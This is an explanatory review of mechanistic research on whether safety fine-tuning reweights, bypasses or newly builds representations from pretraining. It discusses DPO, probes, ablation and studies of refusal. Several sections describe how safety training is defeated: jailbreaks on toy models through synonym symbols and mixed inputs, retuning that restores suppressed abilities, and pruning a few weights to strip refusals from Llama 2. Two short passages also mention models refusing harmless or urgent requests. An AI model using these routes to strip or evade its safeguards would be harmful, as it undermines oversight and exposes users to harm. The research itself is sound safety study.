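# Does safety fine-tuning reweight what a language model learned in pretraining? The mechanistic evidence

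## What pretraining and fine-tuning do, and what reweighting means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which will continue a recipe, a court judgment or a racist rant, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant, and the part called safety and preference tuning makes the assistant more helpful and less harmful.

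Pretraining text already contains a lot about right and wrong, in advice columns, trials, novels and threats. So fine-tuning might improve a model's conduct by building new mechanisms inside the network, or by changing how strongly, and on which inputs, the network uses representations it learned in pretraining. The change is a reweighting if fine-tuning does only the second and forms no new representations.

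### The training stages

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the scale of the training stages for one open model. Its developers pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion tokens of more specialised text, and then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to teach it to handle long documents. They began tuning it as an assistant only after these stages.

Tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the network to predict those responses token by token, much as in pretraining.

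Preference tuning instead uses comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which the model writes two answers to a prompt and a person marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the person's choice. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize this score minus a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of itself. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ. Without the penalty, the model can start producing text that the reward model scores unreliably.

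Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref for the same probability under the frozen copy, called the reference model. The best possible solution to the penalised problem has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The language model can therefore serve as its own reward model. Let P be the ratio π/π_ref for the preferred answer and N the same ratio for the rejected one. The DPO loss, averaged over all pairs, is

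L = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start of training the model and its frozen copy agree, so P = N = 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one. The loss falls to about 0.626. Only movement relative to the reference model counts, so an answer that was already likely earns nothing for being likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same point in other terms: the penalty on drift has not gone away, but enters through the reference model. Each training step raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

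The formula for π* is itself a reweighting, since it multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor. *Neural Thickets* (2026) notes that many researchers read preference tuning this way, and distinguishes such claims about outputs from claims about the network's weights. The distinction matters here because the formula describes only the procedure's ideal output, which a network could produce by weakening an old feature or by forming a new one. Rafailov and colleagues write of "selecting" desired behaviour from a model's wide knowledge and abilities. This is a natural way to describe DPO, but the derivation doesn't show that selection happens inside the network.

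Developers also vary the order of the stages. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through supervised tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO, and one line of OLMo 3 skipped supervised tuning. These models' developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage, so researchers can compare consecutive checkpoints and attribute a change to a particular stage.

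### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

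The MLP's contribution also breaks up into a sum:

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the residual stream. Each kᵢ is a key vector, and the dot product x·kᵢ measures how well the stream matches it. The function f lets strong matches through and keeps weak or negative ones near zero. Each vᵢ is a value vector, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the result. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that a key responds to some pattern in the text and that its value makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO in GPT-2 medium, a small model whose stream has 1,024 numbers and whose 24 layers each have 4,096 key-value pairs.

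Suppose one value vector promotes insults. Fine-tuning could rewrite that vector, or alter its key so that fewer inputs match. It could also leave both alone and shift the residual stream in earlier layers so that it rarely matches the key.

### The tools, and what each can show

Researchers look for a property such as harmfulness as a direction in the space of activations along which the property varies. A feature is a unit of meaning in those activations, usually a direction that is active on only some inputs. Probes and sparse autoencoders find correlations between activations and meanings. Steering, ablation and activation patching can show causation because they intervene on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each method.

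A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, for instance to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, since it may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies harm, such as certain words. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and measure how much less accurate it is.

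Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. A common method takes the average activation on one set of prompts, subtracts the average on a contrasting set, and adds a multiple of the difference. If the output changes as predicted, the direction has causal influence. But a large push can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A direction found on one kind of prompt may also fail on another.

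In ablation, researchers remove part of a network's computation and check how its behaviour changes. To remove a direction w from an activation h, they subtract the part of h that lies along w, which leaves h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. If a behaviour disappears, it depended on that direction. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere.

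Activation patching copies activations from one run or model into another. For example, a researcher might copy a layer's activations from a tuned model into the base model and check whether the base model then declines a request. This can show that a component is enough to cause a behaviour, whereas ablation tests whether the behaviour needs that component. Barez and colleagues caution that the circuits researchers isolate are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

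A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Unlike a probe, it can find features that nobody thought to look for. However, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. And when a feature appears only in the tuned model, tuning may have created it or only rotated an existing one. Barez and colleagues advise treating such findings as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them.

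How much fine-tuning appears to change a model can depend on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity stayed above 0.960 for raw activations but fell as low as 0.557 for the sparse-autoencoder features computed from them. Someone who looked only at the raw activations would conclude that tuning had barely changed the model. But the lower figure may exaggerate the change, since a small shift in activations can push a feature below its threshold and switch it off.

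### Reweighting, bypass and new construction

A toy model shows what reweighting would look like. Suppose pretraining has left a network with two features: u, how clearly the user is asking for help, and h, how harmful the help would be. The network answers when the score s = u − w·h is positive and declines when it is negative. A request for help with a burglary has u = 1 and h = 0.8. In the base model w is 0.5, so s = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the model answers. Tuning raises w to 1.5, so s = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the model declines. A request for a soup recipe, with u = 1 and h = 0.1, scores 0.95 before tuning and 0.85 after, so the model answers both times.

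Both features have the same values before and after tuning, so a probe for harm would do equally well on either model. Intervening on h would distinguish them. Adding 1 to h on the soup request lowers the tuned model's score to −0.65, so it refuses the request, while the base model's score is still positive, at 0.45. Setting w back to 0.5 fully restores the original behavior.

A bypass works differently. Take a key-value pair that promotes insults, and suppose an ordinary provocation gives a match of 0.4 with its key. Tuning makes earlier layers add an offset to the stream that lowers every match by 0.5. The provocation now scores −0.1, f cuts it to zero, and no insult comes out. The key and the value have not changed at all. An unusual prompt with a match of 1.2 still gets through at 0.7. (Strictly, a bypass is a special case of reweighting, because it changes the inputs on which an old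 representation comes into play. It deserves its own name because the old mechanism stays at full strength behind the offset.)

New construction would add to the score a third feature that the base model lacks, such as whether the person asking has authority over the thing in question. No probe could reliably find this feature in the base model, and no change to w could reproduce its effect.

| Hypothesis | Weights | Features | Reversal |
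|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Small changes where the network reads existing features | The same in both models, with different effects on output | Restoring a few weights brings back the old conduct |
| Bypass | Small changes, perhaps spread over many layers; the old mechanism's own weights barely move | The old feature survives but is active on fewer inputs | Cancelling the offset works, and odd prompts may get past it |
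| New construction | Changes that form a representation the base model lacked | At least one has no counterpart in the base model | Removing the new part works, but changing the strength of old features cannot recreate it |

Some of these predictions do little to distinguish the hypotheses. Small weight changes are consistent with all three, since a new feature can be small. Easy reversal is weaker evidence for reweighting than it seems, because removing a newly learned feature would also restore the old behaviour. A better test is whether the base model can be made to produce the fine-tuned behaviour using only what it learned in pretraining.

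Theory does not settle whether fine-tuning can create new features. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a feature with zero strength at the start of tuning stays at zero, so tuning can only use or distort what pretraining supplied. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves nearly the opposite for small networks whose output weights adapt much faster than their hidden ones. In these networks, tuning can build a feature that pretraining never formed while leaving the pretrained features intact, and the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the dimension of the problem. The second model assumes that pretraining leaves unused units vanishingly small rather than exactly zero, so they can still grow. Real networks probably have few exact zeros, so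 tuning may be able to build new features in them, but neither result shows that it does.

Empirical studies tend to find that fine-tuning reuses what a model learned in pretraining. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit, adds a thin wrapper around existing abilities, or bypasses an ability that remains intact. The paper argues that tuning adjusts a pretrained mechanism, so its list covers evidence for that view rather than all results.

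### The superficial alignment hypothesis

An earlier version of the debate focused on models' performance more than their internals. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 selected examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference tuning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

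Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that judges had been rewarding style. They tuned one copy of a base model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% right on a test of school mathematics and the mathematics version got 46.5%, but an AI judge using LIMA's instructions preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data, roughly as a power law. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

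That is a strong objection to the claim that a handful of examples is enough, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning builds something new. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be learning to apply its reasoning better, and test scores can't show whether it is doing that or gaining new abilities.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to rescue the idea by defining it. They measure a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and restate the hypothesis as the claim that access to a pretrained model greatly shortens the program needed for many hard tasks. A program of 4,358 bits, around 545 bytes, raised the largest Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on the same kind of school mathematics, while none of the base models they tested scored above 29.6%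 unaided. For the 7-billion-parameter version, pretraining raised the best attainable score from 1.1% to 67.6%, but reaching that score took a program of about five million bits. After tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. In their account, pretraining makes good performance reachable, and tuning shortens the program needed to reach it. They point out that part of this shortening may come from the tuning data, which included training examples for the same test.

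A short program is suggestive, since 545 bytes leave little room to specify a new skill. But its length limits only how much information someone has to supply, and doesn't show what the network does with that information. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so "alignment" in this debate has mostly meant fitting a model to a task rather than making it good.

### Why refusal and toxicity are partial stand-ins for morality

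Most research on the internals of safety tuning is about refusal or toxic language. Both are convenient to study because a refusal is easy to recognise and software can score toxicity across thousands of outputs. Lee and colleagues used one such scorer, Perspective API, and the value vectors they identified as toxic mostly promote swear words, insults and sexual terms. A model could get a low toxicity score while politely explaining how to cheat an elderly relative out of a house.

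Refusal is closer to conduct, but it is still only a narrow part of it. Refusing is sometimes wrong, as when someone asks how to help a person who has overdosed. Refusal can also depend on surface cues. The LIMA model refused to give out a celebrity's address, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit. The internal account of refusal may also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues note that finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out other representations that matter.

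A moral disposition is a stable tendency to act in morally better or worse ways across situations. It would have to include honesty when a lie is convenient, fairness between people who are not in the conversation, and restraint when nobody has asked for anything forbidden. Evidence that tuning merely bypasses a model's ability to swear is relevant to these traits only if the network handles deceit or cruelty through similar mechanisms, which an experiment on swearing cannot establish.

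## Experiments on small models with known abilities

If a tuned chatbot won't explain how to pick a lock, tuning may have erased the knowledge or only suppressed it. It is hard to tell which in a large model, because nobody has a full list of what the model could do before tuning, and outsiders often don't know what text it was trained on. A failed prompt is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, since another prompt might work. Some researchers therefore build small models with abilities they chose. They know what to look for after tuning, and they can compare the tuned model with one trained without the ability.

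Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) ran a large set of such experiments in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They count a model as having an ability if a linear probe on some layer can read off the right answer for every input in a stated range, even if the model doesn't give that answer itself. An ability can therefore survive fine-tuning without showing in the model's answers. Because this is a fairly low bar for survival, they backed up the probes with other tests.

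### Counting letters

Some of their models needed no pretraining, because the researchers used a software library called Tracr to translate short programs into the weights of three-layer transformers. They therefore knew what each layer computed. One program counted the a's in a string, and another found the fifth-largest letter (with a as the largest). Other models, with about three million parameters, learned their abilities by training on strings of the letters a, b and c from a formal grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols at random into longer strings. An instruction before each string specified one of five kinds of task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters.

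The researchers then tuned the counting models to count b's. In some share of the tuning examples, from none to all, the string had exactly one more b than it had a's, so a model could use the shortcut of counting a's and adding one. They also varied how familiar b-counting was, by making b the letter to count 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the time in pretraining.

One model relied entirely on the misleading pattern, one more b than a, when b-counting had been rare in pretraining and every fine-tuning example contained the pattern. After 10,000 steps, it scored 100% on test strings with the pattern and 0% on strings without it. Its accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 17.5%. Judging by its outputs alone, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count a's and only partly learned to count b's.

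Internally, the tuned model still counted the a's in a string, then added one. Jain, Kirk and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, a small change, often confined to a few components in the later half of the network, that transforms the output of an old ability without replacing it. They use the term for cases like this one, where the result fits the tuning data but fails on the task in general. When b-counting had been common in pretraining, tuning mostly amplified an ability the model already had, and the model learned to count b's correctly even with the trap in 80% of its tuning examples.

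### Looking for the old ability

In the most direct test, the researchers estimated how much removing each neuron would help the model count a's, then removed the neurons with the highest estimates. After gentle tuning, removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored good performance on a's, and performance on b's fell correspondingly. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60%. This is strong evidence that the ability to count a's survived tuning, because a few deletions could hardly have taught it to the network.

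Probes agreed. In most conditions they could read the number of a's from the tuned model's layers about as well as from the original's. The exception was the model for which b-counting had been rare, tuned at the higher of the two main learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

The researchers also retrained the tuned models on their old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. As a control, they took a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining and taught it to count a's. The control needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher learning rate. Models for which b-counting had been common regained a-counting in 100 to 1,000 steps, even at the lower rate, which is 4.5 to 45 times faster than the control. When b-counting had been rare, which is the condition in which wrappers form, recovery took about 3,000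 steps, only 1.5 times faster than the control.

The speed of relearning has another weakness as evidence, because retraining on a task also teaches the task. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem, using one experiment on a simple classification task and another on a one-layer transformer with 4,288 parameters. Researchers suppressed two sets of material, A and B, retrained the model on B alone, and tested it on A. Performance on A returned to 93% of its original level in the classifier and 73% in the transformer. The retraining data contained no examples from A, so most of the recovered ability must already have been in the model.

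To test whether ordinary tuning leaves old abilities alone because nothing in the data trains against them, Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers when asked for the number of a's. Retraining restored the right answers about as quickly as before, and probes could still find the correct count.

They also built a miniature jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. In pretraining, three different instruction symbols all meant "count", but two of them appeared only with the letter a. They then tuned the model to count b's using the third symbol. The tuned model failed when asked to count a's with that third symbol, but it answered perfectly with either of the other two, which served as the jailbreak, provided b-counting had been common enough in pretraining. Even on the failed requests, probes could read the number of a's from the middle layers.

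### Stories with a twist

Counting letters is very different from producing language, so the team repeated the test on models with 91 million parameters that write children's stories. These models were trained on TinyStories, a set of stories written by larger language models and labelled with features such as dialogue or a bad ending. The team tried to stop the models from writing plot twists in three ways. One method tuned them on stories without twists. A harsher method also put the request for a twist in front of some of those stories, so that the models learned to ignore it. A third put the request in front of stories with foreshadowing instead. The team then retrained every model, including a control that had seen no twists in pretraining, on stories that all had twists.

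| Tuning at the higher learning rate | Stories with twists before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories removed | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Removed, and twist requests added to twistless stories | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Removed, and twist requests moved to foreshadowing stories | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control without twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

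The second row is the most informative, because that model and the control began at the same level. After 30 steps of retraining, the tuned model wrote twists 56% of the time and the control 31%. After 3,000 steps the control wrote twists just as often as the tuned model, although it never predicted twist stories as well as the other models did. The percentages are noisy (one model goes from 88% to 50% and back to 75%), and the classifier that judged the stories was right 92% of the time. Removing the twist stories also hid the ability poorly. At the lower learning rate, the model tuned this way still wrote twists 69% of the time before any retraining, so its later recovery is weak evidence. The twist results agree with the counting results but are less conclusive.

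### When tuning really changed an ability

The compiled models show most clearly when an old ability is lost, because the researchers could see which letters the network attended to. The learning rate made the largest difference. At a rate of 0.001, and without the trap, a model built to count a's failed to learn to count b's, getting 27% right. At 0.01 it reached 99% and attended to b's while still attending to a's. At 0.1 it learned to count b's perfectly, but the old attention pattern broke down, and retraining at a low rate did not restore it.

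When every tuning example contained the trap, the model kept its old ability and still attended to a's, even at 0.1. This makes sense because adding one to an existing count already gave the right answer on all the training data, so training did not reward the model for learning more.

To find the fifth-largest letter, the model's first layer sorted the letters and its last layer selected one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to return a letter of a different rank. A learning rate of 0.0001 left the sorting intact, changed only the selection, and gave 91% accuracy. Rates of 0.001 and 0.01 damaged the sorting and gave 29% and 53% accuracy, respectively. At 0.1, the old sorting was gone but accuracy reached 99%, so the model must have found another solution.

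Jain, Kirk and colleagues limited their claim that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities" to learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average, which they say is common practice. But in their own experiments, fine-tuning came close to building something new. At a learning rate of 0.01, the model gained a way of attending to b's that nobody had compiled into it, without losing the old one.

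### Safety tuning in miniature

None of these tasks involves refusal, which two of the same researchers, Samyak Jain and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, studied later with other colleagues in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). They started from the observation that the danger of a request depends on the combination of action and object. "Design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are harmless, but "design a bomb" is not. In their artificial version, each action was a symbol that stood for a fixed way of swapping letters, and each object was a string from a grammar. Strings from one part of the grammar were safe with eight of the ten actions used in safety tuning, and strings from another part with only two. The model, again with about three million parameters, first learned to carry out every action. The researchers then trained it to output a "null" symbol, the equivalent of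 a refusal, for unsafe combinations. They tried supervised tuning, DPO, and unlearning, which here meant training the model towards the refusal and away from the unsafe answer. With all three methods, the model answered safe requests and refused unsafe ones close to 100% of the time.

Next they examined how the weights had changed in the MLPs, especially in the last two layers. Let W be an MLP's first weight matrix before safety tuning and ΔW the change to it. Any such change is a sum of pieces of the form σuvᵀ, where σ is a size and u and v are vectors of length one. For an input a, each piece adds

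σ(v·a)u

to the matrix's output. So v determines which inputs the change affects, and u what it adds to them. Suppose σ is 2. A harmless request with v·a = 0.02 gets a push of only 0.04 along u, while an unsafe one with v·a = 0.7 gets 1.4. The trained models behaved much like this. The effect on safe inputs was close to zero and the effect on unsafe ones much larger, above all after DPO and unlearning. In the deeper layers, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs separated into two clusters.

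Jain, Lubana and colleagues also found that u pointed mostly in directions that W could not produce. This is partly because W turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and even a random u would lie mostly outside that span. The evidence is the comparison with continued ordinary instruction tuning, which produced changes that pointed outside the span much less.

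The researchers supported the causal claim by setting the weights to W + αΔW and varying α. As α rose from 0 to 1, the clusters moved apart and the model's behaviour changed mainly on unsafe inputs. Raising α above 1 made the model trained with supervised tuning, the weakest method, more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe requests.

In successful jailbreaks, v·a was about as small as for safe inputs, so ΔW had little effect and the model carried out the request. One attack used an action symbol that was absent from safety tuning but meant the same as one that had been included, much as a user might translate a forbidden request into Kannada. It succeeded 96% of the time against the more strongly tuned DPO model. Another attack mixed safe and unsafe material in the string and succeeded 97% of the time. Asking for a safe and an unsafe action together worked only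 32% of the time.

Safety tuning made a small, selective change to the model, and the researchers count this among the results showing that such tuning changes a model only minimally. Still, the tuning seems to have done more than reweight existing knowledge, because the model had to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations. The researchers drew that boundary only for the safety-tuning stage, so the model had no earlier reason to represent "unsafe". It probably learned the boundary from parts that it already represented, such as the action and the type of string. A language model that has read thousands of news reports about bombings, by contrast, may already distinguish unsafe inputs before safety tuning. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how tuning can attach a refusal to certain inputs, but it tells us little about whether real models already distinguish those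 inputs.

The team checked some of the results on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), open models from Meta, using short requests such as "design a bomb" and "write a story". Measured by distance to each group's average, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters in the chat versions but not in the Llama 2 base model, though a probe might still have found the distinction there. In Llama 2, the weight changes again lay largely outside the range of outputs the old matrices could produce, and unsafe requests shifted more than safe ones. But Meta had not released a version of Llama 2 with instruction tuning alone, so the team had to compare the chat model with the base model. Differences between those two can come from learning to follow instructions as well as from learning to refuse.

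### The same circuit, with additions

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) instead started with an existing language model, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and mapped how it performed one simple task before and after fine-tuning. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model has to complete with "apple".

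The researchers looked for the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that the model used to find the object in a given box. They replaced signals between heads with signals from scrambled prompts, and so identified a circuit of 72 heads. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still got 66% right, the same as the full model. Guessing would give 14%. The circuit relied mainly on position. Some heads found the box's position in the list, others passed that position along, and a final group used it to retrieve the object. By copying position signals from a prompt about the third box into a prompt about the first, the researchers could make the model name the third object.

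| Model | Tuned on | Full model | The original 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, with all weights free to change | 82% | 72% |

The 72 heads alone recovered between 88% and 97% of each tuned model's performance, and each group of heads kept its role. This is the main evidence that tuning improved an existing mechanism. But these percentages overstate how much of the improvement came from the original heads, which already scored 66% on the task before tuning. Goat gained 16 points overall, and the original heads account for 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new circuit search on Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs.

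Prakash and colleagues got their strongest result by patching between models. They copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads in an arithmetic-tuned model into the base model, which then performed as well as the tuned one. The base model could use these signals without any adjustment, which would be surprising if tuning had created a new encoding for them. But Prakash and colleagues treated every MLP as part of the computation and searched only among attention heads, so they would not have noticed a change like the one Jain, Lubana and colleagues found. They also say that one task and three tuned models cannot establish a general rule.

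Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that the base model was already fairly good at the boxes task, so tuning had a working mechanism to improve. They tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems that the base models mostly got wrong, such as finding least common multiples, and traced the circuits as training went on. Most of the components stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much, which Wang and colleagues describe as the formation of a new circuit. Their measure somewhat favours this result because they kept only the strongest 5% of connections. A slight change in strength can therefore add or drop a connection, while a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does. The objection is still a good one, because tuning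 is most likely to reuse a mechanism when the base model already has a useful one, and rearranging existing components can produce new abilities.

### From small models to real ones

Size may be the least serious obstacle. The circuit results come from models with billions of parameters, and *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that further tuning also restored supposedly unlearned knowledge in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. According to *Training Prompt Matters* (2026), later studies mostly find that tuning changes which inputs activate an ability, and that performance on other tasks drops because these triggers conflict, while the abilities remain intact. Larger models are also trained on more text, so they are more likely to have an ability that tuning can use. In their account, Jain, Kirk and colleagues assume that a model pretrained on a huge body of text will rarely lack every ability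 relevant to a new task.

The length of tuning matters less than one might expect. The letter-counting models kept their old abilities through 10,000 steps of tuning, a substantial number after at most 200,000 steps of pretraining, because each step was small. Whether the result applies to a commercial assistant therefore depends on how far tuning moves its weights, and heavier or longer reinforcement learning could move them further than the tuning in these experiments did.

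The artificial tasks are a bigger problem. Counting has one right answer for each string, so a researcher can say exactly what it would mean for the ability to survive. Cruelty and honesty have no single right answer to check against. They are also more tendencies than abilities, since a model may be able to write a cruel message and almost never do so. A wrapper over letter-counting shows that an ability can outlast the tendency to use it, but not whether the tendency came from pretraining or from tuning.

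## How large and how concentrated the weight changes are

The small models kept their old abilities when tuning changed their weights slightly, but lost some when it changed them a lot. Researchers can measure this change in real models if developers release the weights from before and after a stage of tuning. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the change, ΔW, in each weight matrix.

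### Rank and low-rank tuning

Like the changes in the miniature safety experiment, any ΔW is a sum of pieces of the form σuvᵀ, and its rank is the smallest number of such pieces that add up to it. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and a change to it can have any rank up to 4,096. A rank-one change can be stored as one vector u and one vector v of 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers. A rank-16 change takes 16 times as many, which is 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the number of entries in the full matrix.

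The idea that a model can be tuned by adjusting only a few numbers goes back to work on "intrinsic dimension", which Li and colleagues began in 2018 and Aghajanyan and colleagues applied to fine-tuned language models in 2020. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, turned the idea into a practical method. LoRA freezes the weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + γBA, where γ is a constant. The person running the training chooses the rank of BA in advance. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes LoRA as the leading way to tune a model without adjusting all its weights.

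Measuring the rank of an unrestricted change is harder, because training leaves tiny changes almost everywhere. Suppose ΔW has one piece of size 10 and 100 pieces of size 1. Its rank is 101, but the first piece has half of the total energy (the sum of the squared sizes). Stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the largest piece, giving 200/100 = 2. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the two measures on real weights. By a count of the pieces above 1% of the largest, a supervised tuning update reached 97% of the highest possible rank. Pure noise, made by subtracting one randomly initialised copy of the model from another, came out almost the same, at 99.6%. The update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of the noise, so the update was far more concentrated than the count suggested.

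### How much of a model its refusals depend on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied finished chat models, not the change that tuning had made. In Llama 2 chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, they estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusal but little for ordinary instructions. The paper calls these "neurons", but each is a single entry in a weight matrix. Measured by the rank of the weight matrices, the share was about 2.5%, or fewer than 100 of 4,096. Without this small part, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with nearly all the harmful test requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

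The 3% includes only the weights that matter for safety but mostly not for other abilities. Refusing a request for help with fraud also requires understanding the request, and the weights that mattered most for refusals mattered for general ability too. When Wei and colleagues removed only the most safety-relevant rank from each matrix, accuracy fell to 38%. The 3% figure also doesn't measure how much safety tuning changed the model, because some of these weights may have had almost the same values in the base model.

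Freezing the safety-critical weights also did little to preserve refusals. When the researchers froze two thirds of the weights, starting with the most safety-relevant, further tuning on ordinary instructions weakened refusals almost as much as it did without freezing. They suggest that the new tuning created routes around the old mechanism, which would mean that it bypassed safety rather than harm.

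Researchers can also strengthen refusals with a very small change. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, found a direction ŝ linked to refusal by comparing a chat model's average activations on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. They then changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of W's rows and α sets the strength of the change. The change to each matrix has rank one, and for an input x it adds α(w̄·x)ŝ to the output. With no further training, the refusal rate of Yi-6B-Chat on harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and that of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model rose from 79.5% to 92.7%. Scores on general tests barely changed for most models. The smallest models refused more harmless requests than before, and the share that one half-billion-parameter model complied with fell from 98.6% to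 91.4%.

The edit seems to amplify something already in the model. Abu Shairah and colleagues also applied it to four Dolphin models, whose developers had tuned them to ignore safety constraints. They first had to give these models standing instructions to refuse harmful requests, to produce a refusal signal they could extract. The edit then raised refusal rates in all four, even after they removed the instructions. When they extracted the direction without the instructions, the edit made three of the four models refuse less often. So a rank-one change is enough to strengthen refusal where a model can already represent it, but this does not show that ordinary safety tuning makes such a change.

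### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in weight space that matter for safety and for little else, and found none in the five models they tested from the Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family. If safety tuning adjusted a separate part of the model, its largest changes should lie along such directions.

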